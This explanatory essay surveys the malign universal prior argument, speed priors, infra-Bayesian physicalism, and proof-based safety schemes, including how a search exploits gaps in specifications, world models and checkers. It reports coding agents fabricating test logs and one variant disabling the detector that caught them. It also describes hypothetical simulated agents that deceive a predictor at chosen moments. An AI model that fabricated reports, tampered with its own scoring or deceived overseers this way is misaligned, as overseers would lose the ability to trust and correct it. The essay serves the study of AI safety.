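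### Why the shortest program might take a detour

The universal prior penalizes a program only for its length, not for how much computation it does. A program that simulates another universe in order to predict a camera in ours is therefore not penalized for the extra computation. A loop that runs 10^100 times is shorter to write than one that runs for an arbitrary 30-digit number of steps, although it takes far longer.

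Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and their immediate surroundings, the second simulates the Earth, and the third simulates our universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The third program may be shorter than the first two because the early universe was simpler than a particular room or planet. But it must also specify how to find the person in space and time, which could take many bits. The fourth program might not need most of those bits if the other universe's inhabitants find the person themselves.

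Xu's made-up programming language, python^10, shows how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. Every character of python^10 code must appear ten times, except inside quoted text. Python has a command that runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any python^10 program is to write that command with each character repeated ten times, then quote a normal Python program. If python^10 had a safety feature that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass it. Similarly, a short description of our camera might work by describing another universe, and so depend on what the agents there decide.

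The agents' plan to deceive people need not make the program longer. The program needs only laws that produce agents, who can devise the plan themselves. Like other embedded optimisers, they need no separate code to specify when they depart from the data.

### How many bits does each explanation need?

The following numbers are invented to show how the comparison works, because nobody knows the true values. The honest program specifies our universe's laws and starting state, then the camera's location and how to turn the camera's physical state into bits. The agents' program specifies a different universe and an output channel.

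Two of the entries in the agents' column are probabilities converted to bits, not lengths of code. If only one in a million civilisations tries to influence the prior, the expected contribution of the program that simulates such agents is a million times smaller, which is equivalent to making the program about 20 bits longer. The agents must also divide their effort among many targets. If they choose at random among a billion equally important data streams, the chance that they choose our camera's stream is one in a billion, equivalent to about 30 more bits.

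| Cost in bits (invented) | Honest program | Agents with a shortlist of important streams | Agents without a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 300 | 250 | 250 |
| Finding and reading the camera | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Output channel | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the agents try | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Choice of target | 0 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 1,370 |

With a shortlist, the agents' program has 2^600 times as much weight as the honest one. More camera data would not change this ratio as long as both programs keep matching the data, because both pass the same check. Without a shortlist, the agents would have to spread their effort over data streams in the same proportions as the prior itself. They would then need as many bits to specify our camera's stream as the honest program does, plus the bits to specify their own universe, and the honest program would have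 2^370 times as much weight as theirs.

The laws hardly matter in this example, since every program must specify some universe and removing that row would not change the order. The result depends on whether specifying an output channel and a target together takes fewer bits than locating the camera. If the simplest channel the agents could control took 800 bits instead of 100, the honest program would be 100 bits shorter than even the program whose agents have a shortlist.

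Christiano expects the agents to have the advantage in both terms. They can choose whichever channel is easiest to specify, while the camera's builders put it where it was useful, without considering how a program might find it. The honest program must also pick out the camera from all the places in the universe, most of which contain no data that anyone uses. The agents can rule out those places by simulating the universe and looking, which adds nothing to the length of the program that contains them.

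Xu roughly estimates two parts of this advantage. Because program lengths depend on the machine, agents can concentrate on people whose version of the prior makes the agents' own universe especially short to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version, and that one in 1,000 decisions based on the prior is important. Ignoring the other universes and decisions would let the agents choose a target with 30 to 40 fewer bits. In the invented example, they would then need about 960 bits instead of 1,000, but to win they would need fewer than 630. Most of the reduction would have to come from ignoring places that do not feed data to a predictor, and nobody has measured how many bits that would remove.

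Xu also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with agents, using the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell switches on or off according to its neighbours. Programmers have written its rules in as few as six bytes. Xu allows about eight more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and at most two for an output channel, and considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for the total. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has shown that such a small pattern would produce intelligent life.

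Xu expects an important decision to come with at least a million bytes of relevant data. This suggests that the description of a universe with agents would be a small part of any program that explains all the data. It does not show that the agents' program would be shorter than the intended one, because both have to account for the same million bytes.

### Wrong at chosen moments

The argument is compatible with the universal prior predicting well in general. The agents gain influence only by predicting well, because once their program prints a wrong bit, it fails the check and contributes nothing afterwards. The limit on total errors still applies, so if a 1,000-bit program generates the camera's recording, the predictor can favour the wrong bit at most 1,000 times.

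A predictor could therefore be right a billion times and then wrong once, at a time the agents chose. One of Xu's examples is a decision about which computer program to write and run next. Agents who controlled the forecast behind that decision might get people to run a program that served the agents' goals, or even one that recreated the agents in our universe. The predictor would recover after the next observation, but people might not be able to undo what they had done. Testing the predictor on past data would not reveal the problem, because the agents have every reason to match that data.

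Supporters of the argument disagree about how strong this conclusion should be. Christiano thinks agents probably make up the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far, whenever people use it for a meaningful decision. A later exposition makes the weaker claim that, for some strings, a program containing a reasoner who chooses to print the string is shorter than the program one would naturally expect. If so, the reasoner's program dominates the probability of those strings. This seems plausible, given how many possible programs and strings there are, but it doesn't show that the strings include any recording people will base a decision on. Xu says the argument is closer to a claim that at least one suitable universe exists than to a claim about all universes.

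### A simpler argument about being simulated

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the same case without relying on program lengths. In its example, people have built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what they will observe. During a dispute with an alien civilisation, they ask it whether their president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they accept the aliens' demands instead. The ordinary evidence favours war.

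The Oracle then considers whether it is in a simulation. Simulating only the Oracle and its observations would take little compute, so other civilisations might run millions of these simulations for every real Oracle facing such a decision. They would do this to influence the real Oracles, which cannot tell that they are real. If most simulators want the aliens to win, they can make the simulated president approve after a surrender and disapprove after a war.

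Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, and 60% of them reward surrender while 40% reward war. The real case then has almost no effect on the forecast. The Oracle predicts a 60% chance of approval after surrender and 40% after war, whatever the ordinary evidence suggests. The people who follow this forecast give up their territory, even though the Oracle calculated it correctly and reported it truthfully.

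In the universal prior, description length replaces the number of simulations. The simulators may need to run only one simulation, if it is in an easily described place in a simple universe. An explanation 20 bits shorter has about a million times the weight, so it affects the forecast as much as a million extra copies would. Matolcsi regards the two arguments as otherwise the same. The version with program lengths may be more accurate if the universe is infinite, because there could be infinitely many of both real and simulated Oracles, which would need some kind of weighting. But he thinks its technical details have distracted people from the main point.

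The comparison explains why an honest predictor could be manipulated, though the two versions need different assumptions. The Oracle can be manipulated only if it accepts an argument about how many simulations exist. The universal prior does not reason about simulations, and it favours the agents only if their program is shorter. Someone could therefore doubt that civilisations would run millions of simulated Oracles and still accept Christiano's argument, or accept the simulations and doubt that the agents' program is shorter.

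Matolcsi's version also suggests a different remedy. He thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering how much depends on each case. If the real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one, it matters 1,000 times as much as a million simulations combined, so someone who weights the cases by their consequences would act almost as if the situation were certainly real. A second mistake was to rely on the Oracle's estimate of whether it was in a simulation. A farmer on the disputed border has good reason to doubt that anyone would simulate his life in detail just to deceive an Oracle, but the Oracle may conclude that the farmer does not exist. Matolcsi adds that this probably won't matter in practice in the near future.

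### Is a strange idea of simplicity to blame?

Xu calls the universal prior's measure of simplicity unintuitive, because a program that simulates a whole universe can count as simpler than one that simulates a room. If this were the cause of the problem, a prior that also penalised running time might avoid it. Christiano suspected something similar when he distinguished Solomonoff induction from selection for computational efficiency alone.

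One reviewer of Xu's post disagrees, arguing that the same problem would threaten any sufficiently powerful AI system that meets three conditions. The system prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can reason well enough to estimate what civilisations in other universes would do. The reviewer calls the second condition "cartesian". A system that meets it needs both a theory of how the world works and what the reviewer calls bridge rules, which connect that world to the observations the system receives.

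In the bit accounting, the honest program uses 700 bits for its bridge rule, which finds and reads the camera. Simulators can offer a shorter rule by placing the system's observations where they are easiest to describe in their own universe. The simulation hypothesis might therefore explain the world's physical laws poorly but explain very well why the system sees the world from one particular position. The reviewer illustrates this with a being that wizards have summoned to save their world. The being has some reason to suspect that simulators have targeted it, because its decision matters so much. A milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to suspect this.

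On this account, penalising running time would not reliably solve the problem, because rough conclusions about which civilisations are common and what they want could be enough, without simulating other universes in full. A more robust defence would probably need hypotheses that describe the world without giving the system's own viewpoint a special place. The reviewer offers an informal picture, not a proof, and the third condition leaves room for doubt about existing systems. But a system that is safe only because it cannot yet reason about other universes could become unsafe as its reasoning improves.

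## Does the argument about the universal prior hold, and does it apply to searches that can be run?

Critics have challenged almost every step of Christiano's argument that simulated agents could steer the universal prior's predictions. Some objections expose serious gaps, but none refutes it. The argument is much weaker for searches that people can run, because the programs it depends on would take far too long to execute.

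### The limit on errors

The universal prior's total errors are limited, so agents whose predictions keep departing from the data eventually lose their influence. Some critics conclude that people only need to give the predictor enough data before asking for a forecast.

However, nobody can compute how much data is enough, and the agents may need to depart from accurate prediction only once. According to Christiano, the danger arises only if people get no feedback on some important decisions and the agents can recognise those decisions. He accepts that the fault would not matter if people could check every important forecast and recover from the bad ones.

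The limit does force the agents to choose between strong influence and frequent influence. Suppose they start with the 600-bit advantage from the invented camera example. If they put half their weight on a false continuation at each decision, the forecast gives it a chance of about 50%, and each failure reduces their advantage by one bit. The honest program would catch up after about 600 decisions. If they risk only a thousandth of their weight each time, they can continue for about 416,000 decisions, but each forecast gives the false continuation a chance of only 0.1%.

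The agents can make some false forecasts without penalty because those forecasts are never tested. A system that chooses its own actions observes only the results of the actions it takes. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan describes agents who make a system predict terrible consequences if it departs from a certain policy. The system always follows the policy, so it never gets evidence that the forecast was false.

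The limit on errors also applies only to computable sources, and a world that reacts to an uncomputable predictor may not be computable. Someone with a second copy of the predictor could look up each guess and do the opposite, so the original would always be wrong. The limit is therefore a good defence for many small, reversible decisions, but a poor one for a single irreversible decision.

### Computable agents and an uncomputable prior

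No program can calculate the universal prior exactly, so the agents, who live inside programs, can't calculate it or fully simulate people who do. When they search other universes for people to influence, they can only find people who use some computable substitute. This causes two difficulties.

One problem is delay. The agents would be simulating a world with a predictor that runs the agents' own program. If this makes the simulated agents run at a tenth of normal speed, then when the agents' civilisation is a billion years old, the simulated version is only 100 million years old. Any message the predictor reads at that point is one the agents' ancestors wrote 900 million years earlier, so the agents can no longer change it.

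The other difficulty is that people who want answers in a reasonable time would replace the exact prior with a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. The agents might therefore be able to predict the substitute but influence only the exact prior, which they might be unable to predict.

Defenders reply that influence requires less than full computation. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess what will impress the officials without simulating the government. The agents could also simulate another world up to the moment when someone consults the prior, then follow every possible answer. Specifying the actual answer takes one extra bit per bit of answer. The honest program needs the same extra bits, because it can't compute the answers either. After 500 bits of answers, both programs are about 500 bits longer,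 so the comparison between them is unchanged.

This reply assumes that the agents can approximate the prior well enough that the remaining error doesn't matter. But their approximation has to include worlds whose inhabitants use a coarser approximation, which in turn includes worlds whose inhabitants use an even coarser one. The errors might shrink from level to level, or they might grow until the result has little to do with the real prior. Even a small omission can cause a large error. For example, a calculation can get the forces on an aircraft wing badly wrong if it leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to the wing.

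The defenders get some support from chess programs, which have to model an opponent who is modelling them and can play well even if they treat the deeper levels very crudely. A formal device called a reflective oracle also handles this kind of circularity. It answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random.

People disagree about whether agents could send a useful message through such an oracle. If they always did the opposite of what it predicted, its answers would be noise. If they cooperated with it, several answers might be consistent, and nothing would determine which one it gave. Even so, narrowing 2^100 possible actions to two would convey 99 bits. Nobody in this debate has produced a formal model that settles the question. Christiano's argument requires that the agents predict the prior well enough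 to exploit it, and no one has proved that they could, though the objection does not show that they must fail.

### Agents with different aims

Different civilisations would want different things, so their influences might cancel out, but exact cancellation is unlikely because even a small difference in length gives one program far more weight than another. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) quotes a reply in which Wei Dai argues that people in this position would have strong reasons to work out how the influences are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

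The forecast would be unreliable even if the simulators' influences cancelled out. If the simulators in Matolcsi's example had been evenly split between rewarding surrender and rewarding war, neither group would have controlled the decision, but the Oracle would have given both choices the same chance of approval, whatever the ordinary evidence suggested.

A commenter on Wyeth's post offers a different version of the objection, arguing that a multiverse containing every kind of simulator is compatible with any observation, so people who conclude they are in a simulation learn nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth replies that if only one universe were suitable, the prior would predict its inhabitants' aims, and that even if many were, their inhabitants' aims might have something in common. Disagreement among the agents could therefore stop them from achieving their aims, but it protects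 the predictor only if the honest program has most of the weight.

### The choice of universal machine

The comparison between the honest program and the agents' program depends on the choice of universal machine. If an interpreter between two machines takes 700 bits, switching machines could turn the agents' 600-bit advantage into a disadvantage. People could in principle choose a machine on which the honest program is very short, but they would have to know the honest program first.

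Two defenses of the universal prior conflict. The standard reply to the charge that it is arbitrary is that priors based on different machines almost surely converge on the same predictions as the data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can compute any of these priors, defenders reply that people can use computable approximations, but those approximations need not converge.

The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by always writing the bit that the predictor considers less likely. A computer can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. Yet the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than a 50% chance, however long the sequence gets, so it never learns the pattern. The probability it gives to the whole sequence is at most 2^(-100) after 100 bits and keeps falling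 towards zero.

Every computable predictor has at least one such blind spot, and two predictors can have different ones. If they do, they are not guaranteed to agree in the long run, and may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. Guaranteed convergence requires a prior that nobody can compute, so with any usable predictor the initial choice of machine and method may matter forever.

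Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses a generalised version of Putnam's argument to show that Solomonoff's theory fails to meet two plausible requirements for a universal predictor. It also criticises the claims that the theory justifies Occam's razor and provides an ideal for machine learning. If Sterkenburg is right, a flaw in the universal prior is weaker evidence about practical systems than Christiano's argument might suggest. His criticism does not refute the argument about the exact prior, but it means that each approximation needs a separate analysis, because a proof that the exact prior was malign or benign would not show the same of a particular approximation.

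### A predictor that does not expect to be part of the world

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument. He thought that if the universal prior gave significant weight to simulations because of good reasoning, people should take them seriously too, so the prior was not under attack. He changed his mind in April 2025, after conversations with several researchers at a conference.

Wyeth now thinks the universal prior contains an error that people do not make. It leaves out the fact that anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. Under the prior, the data is as likely to come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust as from a robot's camera. Wyeth thinks this is why the agents' program has an advantage in locating the camera.

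Wyeth does not expect the resulting advantage to be large. If the laws of the agents' universe are a short way of producing intelligence, an honest program could use the same laws to define intelligence, then look for it in our universe. By this reasoning, the honest program would be at most slightly longer than the agents' program. That conflicts with the 600-bit advantage in the invented example, which gave the honest program 700 bits to find and read the camera. The size of the advantage depends on how much knowing that an intelligent being is using the camera helps to locate it, and nobody has measured that.

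He also thinks the agents' advantage would shrink over time. They would intervene at pivotal moments, which he expects to have short descriptions, and few short descriptions exist. Of the first billion moments, at most about two million (0.2%) can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Interventions would therefore become rare, and the predictor would eventually learn not to predict them. Wyeth warns that this could take many years. Wei Dai argues that it might not happen at all, because the agents could end each simulation soon after the intervention and start a new one from an untouched copy.

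The argument also depends on many assumptions about the agents' universe and ours. Their universe has to be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a late moment can take many bits (about 332 for an arbitrary step among the first 10^100). Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong desire to influence other mathematical universes, a desire Wyeth suspects would be a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with civilisations in other universes that they cannot fully simulate. Our own universe has to be computable, and preferably simple.

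Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to a case for the existence of God. A thinking being might find it unlikely that it would be a thinking being and not a rock, and conclude that a creator who cares about thinking beings must have made it. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

One commenter was less persuaded and suggested that the problem lies in how an agent makes decisions, not in its prior. If the agent would never give in to simulators, they would gain nothing by simulating it. Another commenter replied that the agent would first have to recognise the manipulation, but that a malign hypothesis looks like any other belief about the world. This reply is convincing when the false forecast concerns an ordinary fact, such as whether a bridge will hold, but less so when the forecast amounts to an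 open threat, which an agent could have a policy of ignoring.

As of June 2026, LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, the forum's list of posts on the subject, showed nothing newer than Wyeth's post.

### Would it matter if the argument were correct?

Even someone who accepts the whole argument may think it has little practical importance. The agents save bits by looking only for computers that use the prior, but they save less when more computers use it. Suppose a universe contains 2^70 computers similar to the one making the prediction. An honest program needs 70 bits to specify the right one. If only 2^10 of these computers ever consult the prior, the agents need just 10 bits, which saves 60. If all 2^70 consult it, the agents save nothing, and their program still needs bits to describe their own universe.

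On this account, the prior would be least reliable for the first person in a universe to use it for an important decision. But nobody has a working universal prior. A practical approximation could not run the agents' universe, and without doing so it would be hard to infer the aims of an unknown civilisation. The approximation would also have to determine which false forecast would serve those aims. Rough conclusions might be enough for a very capable reasoner, but no one has shown a system drawing them.

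Christiano also thinks the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that contains a hypothesis much more intelligent than itself is using its computing power badly, and its designers would want to fix that anyway.

### What a penalty on running time does

A speed prior takes running time into account as well as length. In a simple version, a program has weight 2^(-length) divided by the number of steps it runs. Every doubling of its running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of length:

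cost in bits = length + log₂(running time)

Levin search orders candidates by the same sum. The following table applies this penalty to the invented camera example. The agents' program is assumed to be slower than the honest one because the agents have to simulate our universe as well as their own. The table also includes a fast program that approximately predicts the camera's data without simulating a universe. All the running times are invented.

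| Program | Cost without time penalty | Running time in steps | Time penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in another universe | 400 bits | 10^150 | 498 bits | 898 bits |
| Full simulation of our universe | 1,000 bits | 10^120 | 399 bits | 1,399 bits |
| Fast approximate model | 5,000 bits | 10^15 | 50 bits | 5,050 bits |

The penalty reduces the agents' weight by a factor of 10^150, but their program still has the highest weight. It loses less than 100 bits of its advantage over the honest simulation, because both programs are slow. A logarithmic penalty can therefore leave a prior malign if the agents' program is short enough.

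A search that people can run has a much stricter limit. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second completes about 2^88 steps in ten years. On that computer, Levin search could reach only programs whose length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of their running time is at most about 88. Running time alone puts both simulated universes far over that limit. Counterexample-guided synthesis, evolutionary search and the training of neural networks can find much longer programs, but they can't run a candidate for 10^120 steps either.

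No experiment has shown simulated agents steering a predictor as Christiano describes, and these running times help explain why. The evidence that trained networks can learn to search comes from programs that run quickly and contain no simulated civilisations.

A speed prior pays for its protection with weaker guarantees. For the first n bits from a source without randomness, the limit on wrong guesses rises from the length of the source's program to

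length + log₂(time needed to produce n bits)

Suppose a 1,000-bit program needs n² steps to produce n bits. After a billion bits, the limit has risen only from 1,000 to about 1,060. But if the program needs 2^n steps, the limit is 1,000 + n, which is more than the total number of guesses. The limit then guarantees nothing about the speed prior's accuracy, even though the source has a short description.

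One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a predictor with a hard cut-off, which considers only programs below a certain length and running time. This predictor is computable, and its errors are limited relative to those of the best program within the cut-off. Another commenter pointed out that almost any practical cut-off would exclude a full simulation of our universe. The predictor would then have to rely on whatever fast program worked, which might be a better prediction method with goals of its own.

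The first commenter replied that science also uses fast approximations, and cited the limit on errors. The second answered that a program with its own goals could choose when to be wrong and still stay well within that limit, and offered about $400 for a convincing explanation of why the limit would exclude such programs. A cut-off therefore removes simulated universes, but not the more general problem of embedded optimisers.

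### Better priors

Christiano sees the malign prior as an example of a problem that could also affect neural networks. Any learning method has a prior of some kind, because it favours some explanations over others before it is trained on any data. If that prior is poor, the best explanation of the data may be a program that uses a better prior.

An intelligent agent can improve on a random choice of programs just by thinking. For example, it can concentrate on worlds that would explain why it exists and in which its decisions matter. Suppose specifying the true explanation takes 1,000 bits under the outer predictor's prior but only 700 under the agent's better prior. If describing the agent takes fewer than 300 bits, a program that describes the agent and lets it find the explanation is shorter than one that specifies the explanation directly.

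Christiano worries that such an agent may answer the training questions well but generalise badly to the questions people care about, or that it may predict well only while doing so serves some unrelated goal. He thinks it is unclear how serious either problem is in practice.

Christiano's preferred remedy is to improve the outer prior until an inner agent has little to gain. If the outer predictor needed only 710 bits for the true explanation, the agent would have to fit into fewer than 10 bits. The outer prior only has to be about as good as any prior the system could learn, but this is difficult because people cannot write down everything that makes an explanation plausible to them. Christiano has proposed trying to learn a suitable prior, but this is a research direction and not a working defence.

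### Hypotheses without a privileged viewpoint

Simulators gain an advantage by offering shorter bridge rules, which connect the physical world to the agent's observations. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at MIRI, wants to remove that advantage. In the interview with Filan, she explains that most theories of ideal agents need bridge rules because they treat the agent as separate from its environment.

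Bridge rules also make absurd theories look simple. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel turns black. The system could consider a theory in which the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels are black. Described in terms of pixels, this is a small addition to the old theory. A physicist would reject it at once, because nothing in physics gives that camera a special role.

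Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which hypotheses describe the whole world rather than the agent's observations. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the hypothetical world where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. The agent therefore needs no separate bridge rule, and simulators gain nothing by offering a shorter one.

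The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to model exactly. An ordinary Bayesian agent uses one probability distribution over what might happen, while an infra-Bayesian agent can use a set of distributions and chooses the action with the best expected result under the least favourable one. It can therefore be guaranteed a minimum expected result even if part of the world follows no pattern it can describe.

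Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents in the same universe would reach the same conclusions from the same evidence. If so, an AI system would not become convinced that it was in a simulation when its user, with the same evidence, had no reason to think so. She notes that some systems with the usual separation between agent and environment might discover physicalism for themselves, which would reduce the need to build it in.

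Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one advantage of malign hypotheses, but doubts this is enough. Some proposed safeguards make a system ask for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. If such a safeguard ignores hypotheses with less than a billionth of the total weight, it will consider the honest program only if that program is at most about 30 bits longer than the agents' program. Kosoy thinks physicalism could bring the difference within that limit, because the agents' program would no longer explain anything about the laws of physics that the honest one did not.

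## Can a search over agent designs be trusted if every accepted design comes with a proof?

Some AI safety researchers want to control powerful AI by running only designs that come with a proof of safety. An agent is a program that chooses actions to reach a goal, and people would first specify in a formal language what makes one safe. A search would then look for a design and a proof that it meets the specification. The search could be arbitrarily powerful and opaque, because the decision to run a design would depend only on whether a proof checker accepted its proof.

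### Machines that act on proofs

In the 2002 paper that describes Levin search, Hutter also gives an algorithm that searches through proofs. It starts from a slow program that solves a problem correctly. The algorithm looks for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time, and it spends most of its own time running whichever of these programs has the best time limit for the current input. If a program has such a proof and its time limit on input x is t(x), the algorithm needs at most

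5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

steps, where c and d do not depend on x. On large inputs, it can therefore be nearly as fast as the best program anyone could prove correct. However, c grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so a proof of 1,000 bits makes it larger than 2^1000. The specification leaves little room for loopholes, because the slow program fixes the right answer to every input.

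In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an agent that rewrites its own code. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. It changes its code when it finds a proof that doing so now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. The change can replace the part that searches for proofs, so one wrong axiom could affect how the machine judges every later design. The proofs also concern reward, not safety, so if the reward had a loophole, the machine could correctly prove that exploiting it was an improvement.

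### From proofs about programs to proofs about the world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applies the same idea to safety. It divides the work into finding the knowledge and algorithms a task needs, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI could do most of this, but people would remain in charge of the specification, and AI would not be allowed to write the proof checker. A checker can be small enough that the one for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has only 300 lines of Python.

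In their plan, the hardware also checks proofs. To stop a terrorist group from making a virus, for example, graphics processors would run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines would work only with a proof of safety. They expect most approved programs to be ordinary code, because the inner workings of neural networks seem too messy to verify.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving systems safe is the only path to guaranteed control. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. The inference from no proof to a possible violation is sound for a finite formal model, because someone could in principle check every state. But people may fail to find a proof that exists, or the shortest one may be too long to write down. The model may also allow violations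 that are impossible in the real machine and omit ways the machine can fail.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) address this gap by adding an explicit world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without one, people can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, not whether an action harms someone. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues call this family of methods guaranteed safe AI.

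### One design, followed through the scheme

For example, an agent might control the gate of a reservoir. The safety specification requires that the water never rise above 10 metres. The world model updates the water level once an hour. In this model, rivers add at most 30 centimetres an hour and the open gate removes 40. The search proposes a controller that opens the gate fully whenever the level is above 9 metres.

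The proof is short. If the level is at most 9 metres, the next hour's inflow can raise it to at most 9.3. If it is between 9 and 9.3 metres, the gate removes more than the rivers can add, so the level falls. A reservoir that starts at or below 9.3 metres therefore stays there. The proof can be valid and the controller can still cause a disaster, because the guarantee depends on four other things:

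| What has to be right | Assumption in the example | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | Keeping the water below 10 metres is all that matters | The controller releases so much water that it floods a town downstream |
| World model | Rivers add at most 30 centimetres an hour | A long storm adds 50 centimetres an hour |
| Checker | It rejects every invalid proof | A soundness bug lets an unsafe controller pass |
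| Machine | The computer, sensor and gate work as modelled | The sensor sticks at 8 metres while the water rises |

The specification also lets the controller choose among many safe releases. An embedded optimiser could use that freedom to pursue its own goal.

### How a strong search uses up the margin

With this controller, the water can rise no higher than 70 centimetres below the limit, a margin nobody asked for. Suppose the operators want to generate electricity, so they ask the search for the accepted controller that keeps the most water. The best one has an equally valid proof, but it releases only enough water each hour to bring the level down to 9.7 metres, because the rivers can then raise it to exactly 10.

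If the rivers add 35 centimetres in one hour, the first controller lets the water reach at most 9.35 metres. The second can let it reach 10.05 metres, which is above the limit. The search caused this by using the whole margin to store water, without having to look for a mistake in the world model.

A search can likewise exploit errors in any of the four assumptions. If the specification fails to prohibit a profitable action that should be forbidden, the best-scoring design may use it. If the world model contains an easy way to remove water that does not exist in reality, a design that relies on it will score well. If real solutions are rare and the search can reach a bug in the checker, most accepted designs may exploit the bug. Strengthening one part helps only until a flaw in another becomes the easiest way to pass.

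Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to measurable stand-ins for harm. They also exclude goals that a system could always satisfy a little more, so that a system can meet the specification completely and have nothing left to optimise. The first reservoir controller meets its specification in this way, but asking for the most water brings back the pressure to optimise.

They also give a simple estimate of how errors in the world model weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a design proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

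(1 - ε)^n

With hourly steps, the guarantee for a year is about 99% if ε is one in a million and about 42% if ε is one in 10,000. These figures are valid only if ε holds for the design people run. If engineers measured ε while running cautious controllers, it may be far too low for a controller that takes the reservoir to levels nobody has observed.

### The compression library with two bugs

zlib is a widely used C library that compresses and decompresses files. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI converted it to Lean on its own, passed the test suite and proved the code correct. An early version of one of the main theorems stated that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte returns the original. By June 2026, the theorem covered any data up to a size limit set by whoever calls the function.

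That theorem would also be true of a "compressor" and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. The real library's proofs covered more, including the DEFLATE compression format itself.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from kirancodes.me, describes removing the theorems and documentation from a verified library and asking a Claude agent to attack the remaining code. The agent did not know the code had been verified. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs, for about 19 hours. Over roughly 105 million runs, they found no memory errors in the library's own code but uncovered two bugs.

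One bug was in the part that reads ZIP archives, for which nobody had stated a theorem. That code used the file size given in an archive's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need when they run. A calculation of how much memory to reserve could overflow, causing the runtime to reserve too little and then write past the end. This affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and a fix was awaiting approval when the author wrote about it.

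Neither bug contradicted a theorem. The first came from a missing specification and the second from the machinery that runs the verified code. The result still favours verification, because no bugs were found in the part that the proofs covered. That is also a reason to expect a search for working attacks to concentrate on the uncovered parts. For an AI agent, those parts could include its tools, its network connections and the people who read its output.

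### When tests replace the proofs

Proving that a change to an AI agent is beneficial is so difficult that the Darwin Gödel Machine, the best-known recent system inspired by the Gödel machine, relies on tests instead. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built it in 2025 to search over coding agents, each made up of a fixed language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. The system chooses an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

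Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compared several possible solutions.

The researchers also used the system to try to stop agents from fabricating output. Some agents had claimed to run tests and produced realistic logs of the results without ever using the testing tool. The researchers wrote a function to detect this, which relied on markers in the log that showed when an agent had really used a tool. Despite instructions to leave the markers alone, one variant removed the code that recorded them. This disabled the detector, so the variant got a perfect score without solving the problem.

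This one reported case does not show how often such a search would attack its own detector, but the cause is clear from the design, which let candidates edit part of the system that scored them. Tegmark and Omohundro's rule that AI may write the code and proof but not the checker would forbid this. A proof would help only if the specification required honest reports and the evidence of tool use came from something the candidate could not change.

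### Dickson's critique

In a 2024 LessWrong post, Andrew Dickson criticized formal verification for AI safety, mainly because proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. A proof about a model guarantees something about reality only to the extent that the model is accurate. Engineers can model simple machines well, but the threats that most worry safety researchers involve things like human bodies and minds, which are far too complicated to model that well.

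Dickson adds that a prediction needs detailed data about the starting conditions as well as good laws, and nobody can collect that data for a person or a society. He doubts that AI will solve these problems before dangerous systems arrive. Anyone who relied on a proof about a physical device would also have to keep inspecting the device to confirm that it still matched the model.

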